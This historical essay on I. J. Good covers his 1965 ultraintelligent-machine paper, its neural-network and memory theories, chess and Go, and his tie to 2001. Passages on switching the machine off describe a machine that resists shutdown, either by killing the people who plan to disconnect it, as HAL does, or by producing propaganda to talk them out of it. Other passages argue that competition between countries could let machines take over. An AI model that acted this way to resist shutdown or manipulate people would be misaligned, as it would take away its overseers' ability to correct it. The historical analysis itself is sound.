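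Good reasoned that the galaxy probably contained many inhabited planets and that intelligent, self-copying machines would have had plenty of time to spread across it. To explain why they had not taken over the Earth, he speculated that telepathic "Chief Entities" governed the galaxy and kept the machines away from Earth, leaving humanity in something like a nature reserve.

This argument extends the intelligence explosion to the galaxy and proposes a different solution to the problem of control. In the 1965 paper people depend on the machine's cooperation, but here a stronger power restrains the machines. The argument is very weak evidence for such a power. There are simpler explanations for the absence of alien machines, the simplest being that nobody nearby has built any, and Good had no sound evidence for telepathy.

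Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) brought the problem of a disobedient machine to a much larger public. In the film, the spaceship's computer HAL 9000 kills most of the crew after learning that they mean to disconnect it. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces a memo that Kubrick sent on 22 September 1965 to Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company. Kubrick wanted somebody with "his eye on the future of computers" to advise on dialogue and jargon, and asked whether IBM could lend him a person from England. Good lived in England and had consulted for IBM, but the passage about the expert does not name him and may not have led to Good's involvement in the film.

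Filming began on 29 December 1965, according to Open Culture's *Rare 1960s Audio* (2012), and History of Information says Good advised during the filming. He therefore most likely did so between the autumn of 1965 and his move to Virginia. The photograph that Banks printed shows him with Fred Ordway, one of the film's technical advisers. It isn't clear what Good contributed to HAL, if anything. His questions about pain and dismantling would have suited the scene in which an astronaut disconnects the computer and it pleads with him to stop, but a screenwriter could have thought of that without him.

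### Switching the machine off

In Virginia, Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within a few decades. He wanted people to found an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards. He still thought of computers as a possible protection against war, and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" in which they would help countries to cooperate.

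The paper also discussed the most obvious safeguard, pulling out the plug. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", although Turing thought the human species would still feel "greatly humbled". Good imagined a computer producing propaganda against the opponents of machines. This is a serious problem for the safeguard, because a switch is useful only while the people beside it are willing to use it, and a machine that could talk them out of it would not need to guard its power supply. Even without propaganda, they might hesitate to turn off a machine that was running their hospitals or designing their medicines.

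HAL had already illustrated how a machine that learns of a plan to switch it off can act first. The safeguard therefore works best against a machine that doesn't know about it, and an ultraintelligent machine would surely discover the plan.

### "Extinction" in place of "survival"

After Good's death, Barrat went to Blacksburg to ask Good's friends about the intelligence explosion. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend for about thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind. Pendleton later gave Barrat papers that included a short autobiography, which Good had written in the third person in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Barrat reports that nobody read it aloud at the ceremony.

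In the passage Barrat quotes, Good wrote that his opening sentence dated from "during the Cold War" and that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Writing about himself in the third person, he said that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and that "He thinks we are lemmings".

The evidence that Good wrote this is fairly strong. Barrat quotes a document he had in hand, and Pendleton remembered the change of mind before she found the document. But the passage comes only through Barrat, whose book argues that AI may end the human era and who is careless with details. He gives Good's birth year as 1915 instead of 1916, places him in "Hut 18" at Bletchley instead of Hut 8, and dates the IBM evaluation of the Perceptron to 1960, at least a year late. These errors are in Barrat's own narrative, however, and such mistakes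 are much less likely in a passage copied from a page.

It is harder to judge how firmly Good held the new view. He wrote only that he "suspects" it, in a playful biography, and in the quoted passage he gave one reason and no detailed argument. It is also unclear when he changed his mind. When Banks interviewed him in December 1993, Good talked about the 1965 paper without mentioning any doubts, but Banks did not ask about the dangers.

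Replacing one word with its opposite also makes the change look larger than it was. Good had written of extermination in 1959 and of the uncertain sign of the machine's value in 1965, so he had long thought a catastrophe possible. By 1998 he apparently thought it likely, and his new reason was competition between countries. The docility condition concerns a single machine and its builders. Competition can push them to go ahead even if they know that another year's work would make the machine safer, because a rival country may not wait.

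## The brain-like machine that Good proposed

The intelligence explosion, the keyneses and a first sketch of the hardware take up about four of the 1965 paper's 58 pages. Most of the rest concerns how an ultraintelligent machine might remember things, understand language and move from one thought to the next. Good expected the first such machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, in which many simple units pass signals through connections of adjustable strength. He looked to the brain for clues to the machine's design but did not offer a detailed design himself.

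### Why a network

Good put the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, at about five billion nerve cells with thousands of connections each. He expected electronics to be a million times faster than nerve cells, but a computer that did one thing at a time would still be 5,000 times slower than a cortex with all its cells at work. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once.

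Good saw a weakness in this argument. Nerve cells are unreliable, so the brain may repeat much of its work several times, and a machine with dependable parts might need far fewer operations. In 1993 he told Banks that he had thought networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine, a more cautious claim than the one in the paper.

Wiring was the obvious practical difficulty, so Good suggested giving many of the units a tiny, very short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two units would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the accuracy of the tuning would set the strength of the connection. The machine would learn by improving the tuning. He did not work out how many frequencies this would take, or how units with thousands of neighbours would avoid interference.

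### Assemblies and subassemblies

Hebb's cell assemblies are groups of nerve cells that often fire together, which strengthens their connections until the group acts as a unit. Good took each burst of firing to last about half a second. During the burst, the assembly suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex enough to stop any other assembly from taking over, which is why people have roughly one conscious thought at a time. A word or familiar phrase often has its own assembly, and a ten-second sentence is a sequence of about twenty assemblies.

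In Good's modified version, when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller, more tightly connected groups inside it, called subassemblies, go on firing, typically for about ten seconds and sometimes for several minutes. They are too weak to dominate the cortex, and Good thought they might correspond to thoughts just below consciousness. Assemblies for related things share subassemblies, so those still active from recent thoughts make some assemblies more likely to fire. Which assembly fires next depends on these active subassemblies, the assembly that has just fired and the current input from the senses.

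Good illustrated this with A. C. Aitken, a mathematician who could recite hundreds of digits of pi. If Aitken had one assembly for each of the ten digits, the current digit could not determine the next, because every digit has many different successors in pi. But the last six digits could, if no run of six occurs twice in the stretch he had memorised. For example, 5 follows 415926. Each digit's subassemblies die out at different times, so those still active at any moment record which digits came recently and in what order. The theory therefore predicts that Aitken would fail if he recited too slowly, and the slowest speed he could manage would indicate how long subassemblies last. Good did not report that anybody had tried this.

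The psychologist Peter Milner had found that nothing in Hebb's original version stopped the firing from spreading until the whole cortex was a single assembly. He proposed that nerve cells inhibit their neighbours. Good added a control centre deep in the brain, an idea he took from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. This centre would send out more inhibition as the cortex became more active. Good conceded that Milner's version might not need subassemblies. Milner had suggested that cells which receive some stimulation without firing stay easier to fire for a few seconds, and this could also carry recent thoughts forward.

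### How much of the cortex a word occupies

Good estimated the size of an assembly from a method of indexing documents with punched cards. Each card has N positions, and each index term stands for v of them, chosen at random. A clerk who files a document under m terms punches all of their holes in the same card. The card can distinguish the most combinations when about half of its positions have holes, so

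(1 − v/N)^m = 1/2, which gives v/N = 1 − 2^(−1/m).

He set m to 20 because twenty questions are usually about enough to identify something in the parlour game. This gives 1 − 2^(−1/20) ≈ 0.034, so a word would occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex, or some 170 million nerve cells. Each cell would belong to very many words, and losing a single cell would hardly matter.

Good called the figure "not much better than a guess". It depends heavily on the number of questions in the parlour game, since ten would give 1/15 and forty about 1/58. The brain may also use its cells less economically than the best punched-card system.

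### The learning rule

In Good's machine, each connection has one of a limited set of strengths. A connection has a small chance of moving up one step in strength when it helps to activate or inhibit a unit, and a small chance of moving down one step when it has been idle for a certain time. Strong connections are less likely to rise and more likely to fall than weak ones, which keeps connections from all ending up at the maximum.

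He gave no figures, but simple ones show how the rule works. Suppose that strength s runs from 0 to 10, that a used connection rises with probability (10 − s)/1,000, and that an idle one falls with probability s/1,000. If the connection is in use for a fraction f of the time, the average change at each step is

f(10 − s)/1,000 − (1 − f)s/1,000 = (10f − s)/1,000.

The strength therefore drifts towards 10f, where f is the fraction of the time the connection is in use. A connection in use 30% of the time stays at a strength of around 3, so the strength roughly records how often the connection has been useful. Memories that are not recalled fade, as they do in people.

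The changes to connections have to be rare because so much of the network is active. If every assembly fills a thirtieth of the cortex and lasts half a second, an average cell takes part in an assembly every fifteen seconds, or nearly 4,000 times in a waking day. Connections that changed at every use would soon lose their record of the past.

Good thought that the machine's childlike education by reward and punishment would work better if it had eyes, a sense of touch and artificial limbs, because a teacher can see what a robot is doing. But his rule strengthens a connection when it helps a unit to fire, whether or not the machine then does the right thing. He mentioned pleasure centres in the brain that reinforce successful behaviour, but did not explain how a reward would be directed to the responsible connections among billions of others.

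Good thought a baby's first achievement, becoming familiar with objects and sounds, was more remarkable than anything it learns later. If so, he wrote, most of the struggle would be "the construction of a machine with the intelligence of an ape". This argument supports his view that the step from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence would be cheap, but it rests on his impression of babies, which he did not back with any measurement.

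### Recalling a memory

Good thought that human memory was impressive for its recall and not for its capacity. Nobody can learn more than about ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the early 1960s could already store that many. Finding the right one was much harder. He compared it to a library search, in which the memory is a document D and the clues are index terms W₁ to W_m. If the clues are independent, then

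log P(D | W₁, ..., W_m) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + ... + I(D : W_m).

P(D) is the prior probability, before any clues, that D is the wanted memory. I(D : W) is the mutual information, the logarithm of the factor by which clue W multiplies that probability. The formula is Bayes' theorem in logarithms, and adding up the clues resembles how codebreakers scored evidence at Bletchley Park.

Suppose somebody is trying to remember which of 1,000 equally likely acquaintances told a certain story. The storyteller was a musician, as are 100 of the acquaintances, so this clue multiplies the probability for each musician by 10. The storyteller also lived in Leeds, as do 50 of the acquaintances, so this clue multiplies the probability for each of those 50 by 20. The probability for each person who fits both clues is therefore 1/1,000 × 10 × 20 = 1/5. This is correct if musicians are as common in Leeds as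 elsewhere, because five people then fit both clues.

Suppose that, instead of the Leeds clue, we know that the storyteller played the violin, as 50 of the acquaintances do. The factor is still 20 and the formula still gives 1/5. But every violinist is a musician, so the formula counts the same information twice. Fifty people fit both clues, and the true probability is 1/50.

Good corrected for this by adding terms for pairs of clues, triples and so on. In the violin example, the correction for the pair divides the answer by 10. Chess has a similar effect in the other direction, since two bishops together are worth more than twice as much as one. The number of corrections is a problem, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion triples. The pairs alone are over 9,000 times as numerous as the words of storage in the Atlas's fast memory.

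Good thought the brain might store these corrections in its subassemblies. If assemblies B and C have just fired, each supports A through the subassemblies it shares with A. Adding the two amounts of support would count the subassemblies common to all three twice, so the total is |A.B| + |A.C| − |A.B.C|, where the bars stand for the strength of each shared set. If each assembly fills a thirtieth of the cortex, the overlap shrinks thirtyfold with every assembly added, and no nerve cells are left in it after six or seven. He didn't think this was much of a handicap, because statisticians usually ignore such complicated interactions.

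He also believed that the brain searches its memories in parallel. His first argument, that nerve cells are much too slow to check thousands of memories one by one, is a good one. His second is weaker. Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of word frequencies required the effort of finding the r-th most common word to grow only as log r, which Good thought unlikely in a serial search. But a serial search that halves the possibilities at each step finds one word among 30,000 in fifteen steps.

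### *The Estimation of Probabilities*

Even the first, uncorrected formula needs a factor for every combination of a clue and a memory, and most combinations have never occurred. Estimating the factors by counting past cases would give those combinations a factor of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single clue that had never occurred with a memory would rule that memory out, however strongly the other clues pointed to it.

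Good referred readers to his book on such problems, *The Estimation of Probabilities* (1965). One remedy is to add a constant k to every count. If ten throws of a die produce no six, the raw estimate for a six is 0. Adding 1 to the count for each face gives 1/16, and adding 1/2 gives 1/26. W. E. Johnson, a Cambridge philosopher, had derived this kind of estimate from simple assumptions in 1932, but his derivation did not determine k. Good told Banks that he treated k as uncertain too and gave it a probability distribution, because the unevenness of the other counts is evidence about k.

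Good applied this theory to the recall problem, but it probably didn't originate there. He traced the work to Johnson's problem, and the book was the only part of his research at IDA he was willing to discuss. He had also developed an idea of Turing's about code words into a formula for the chance that the next word in a text will be a new one. In its simplest form, the formula divides the number of words seen exactly once by the length of the text so far, in words. If 300 words have appeared once each in a text of 1,000 words, the chance is about 30%.

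Meaning can also help when counts of how often words occur together fail to show a connection. A person who has never come across "ferry" and "fare" together still sees the connection, because ferries resemble buses and buses have fares. Good therefore wanted the machine to group words that occur in similar company with other words. He called the study of such groupings "botryology". Among other methods, he suggested calculating a list of numbers for each index term and each document from a table of how often they occur together. The correlation between a term's list and a document's list would measure how relevant the term was to the document. He expected the amount of calculation to be "exceedingly great".

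### Why store meanings

People often remember what a passage meant long after they have forgotten its wording, and Good argued that this saves space. If each proposition has 100 possible wordings, a memory that stored wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 associations to link two propositions, while one that stored meanings would need only one. The figure of 100 was "a pure guess", but even with ten wordings per proposition, storing meanings would cut the number of associations by a factor of 100.

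A machine could save as much by converting every statement into one standard wording. Good thought that inventing a language with a single form for each proposition might be impossible, or might itself require an ultraintelligent machine. He expected a neural network to avoid the problem because two wordings of the same proposition would leave similar subassemblies active. The network could then learn to treat them alike without its designers having to define meaning.

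### Chess and Go

Good valued chess programs because they shed light on machine thought and were not too hard to write. But a program with a memorised opening trap could beat a grandmaster without any thought, which he called "a hollow victory". In the 1965 paper, written by May 1964, he proposed randomized chess. The players shuffle White's back row before the game, keeping the bishops on squares of opposite colours, and Black's pieces mirror White's.

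There are 16 ways to place the bishops, then 6 for the queen, 10 for the knights and 3 for the king and rooks, or 2,880 in all. Half of these are left-to-right reflections of the other half, which leaves Good's figure of 1,440. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced a similar game in which the king must start between the rooks. That rule reduces the 2,880 to 960.

Turing had taught Good to play Go. *New Scientist* published Good's article *The Mystery of Go* on 21 January 1965. It cites the seventh 1964 issue of a Tokyo monthly, so Good most likely finished it in the second half of 1964 or the first weeks of 1965, around the start of his time at Oxford. The British Go Association's *Go in Britain* misnames the article "The Magic of Go" and adds that Good explained the rules on television two weeks later.

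Good proposed measuring the skill in a game by the number of grades of player it has, where players in each grade beat those in the grade below at odds of 2 to 1. Go has about thirty grades, and the children's game of Boxes has about three. He thought Go would be harder to program than chess because its principles are vaguer, and experts often cannot explain why one move is better than another. A programmer would have to put these judgements into exact terms or write a program that learned. Go did prove harder to program. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but none beat a Go player of similar standing until 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo used neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself.

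Good did the preparatory work for "A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess" at Trinity College. The paper came out in *Machine Intelligence 2* (1968), the proceedings of a workshop at the University of Edinburgh in September 1966. So he probably wrote most of it at Oxford, although it appeared after he had moved to Virginia.

### Comparison with current neural networks

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, neural networks trained on trillions of words to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. They resemble Good's machine in several ways. A word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The networks run on thousands of linked chips, each of which performs thousands of multiplications at once. After the first stage of training, developers reinforce good answers and discourage bad ones. Good also wanted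 his network to be able to use an ordinary computer and a large retrieval system, and language models now run programs and search the web.

His treatment of meaning is close to modern practice too. He suggested representing a statement's meaning by its effect on the listener's next thought, measured by how much more likely each assembly is to fire next after the listener hears the statement than after hearing its denial. A language model gives a probability for every possible next word, so a researcher can measure a sentence's effect in much the same way. Language models also represent words as lists of numbers, as Good proposed for index terms.

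These similarities are not evidence that Good influenced the designers. Rosenblatt had already built a learning network when Good began the paper, and in 1950 Turing had proposed educating a "child machine" with rewards and punishments. The designers could have taken the same ideas from either of them or reached them independently.

The most important difference is the method of learning. Developers train current networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how a small change in the strength of each connection would affect that error. They then adjust each strength in the direction that reduces the error. This solves the problem that Good left open, of finding the connections responsible for a success or failure, and his paper contains nothing like it. Some developers save memory by storing strengths at a limited number of levels and rounding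 each change up or down at random, which loosely resembles Good's random steps, but backpropagation still determines which way each strength tends to move.

Current networks have no subassemblies either. Most language models keep a record of the earlier text and calculate, for each new word, how much weight to give every part of it. Like Good's subassemblies, this record lets the recent past help select what comes next, but it does not die away after ten seconds. Good thought a machine might improve on the brain by holding somewhat more than twenty assemblies at once, and some models can now take in hundreds of thousands of words at a time. Engineers connect the chips that run large networks with wires and optical fibre rather than tiny radios.

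Good was also wrong about the order in which a machine would learn. He expected it to become familiar with the physical world first, as a baby does, and then to learn language from a teacher. Instead, language models learned to write fluent prose from text alone, years before robots could handle everyday objects with close to an ape's skill. The models also needed far more instruction than a child does. Good allowed for ten million statements in a person's lifetime. At ten words each, that is 100 million words, less than a ten-thousandth of the text used to train a large model.
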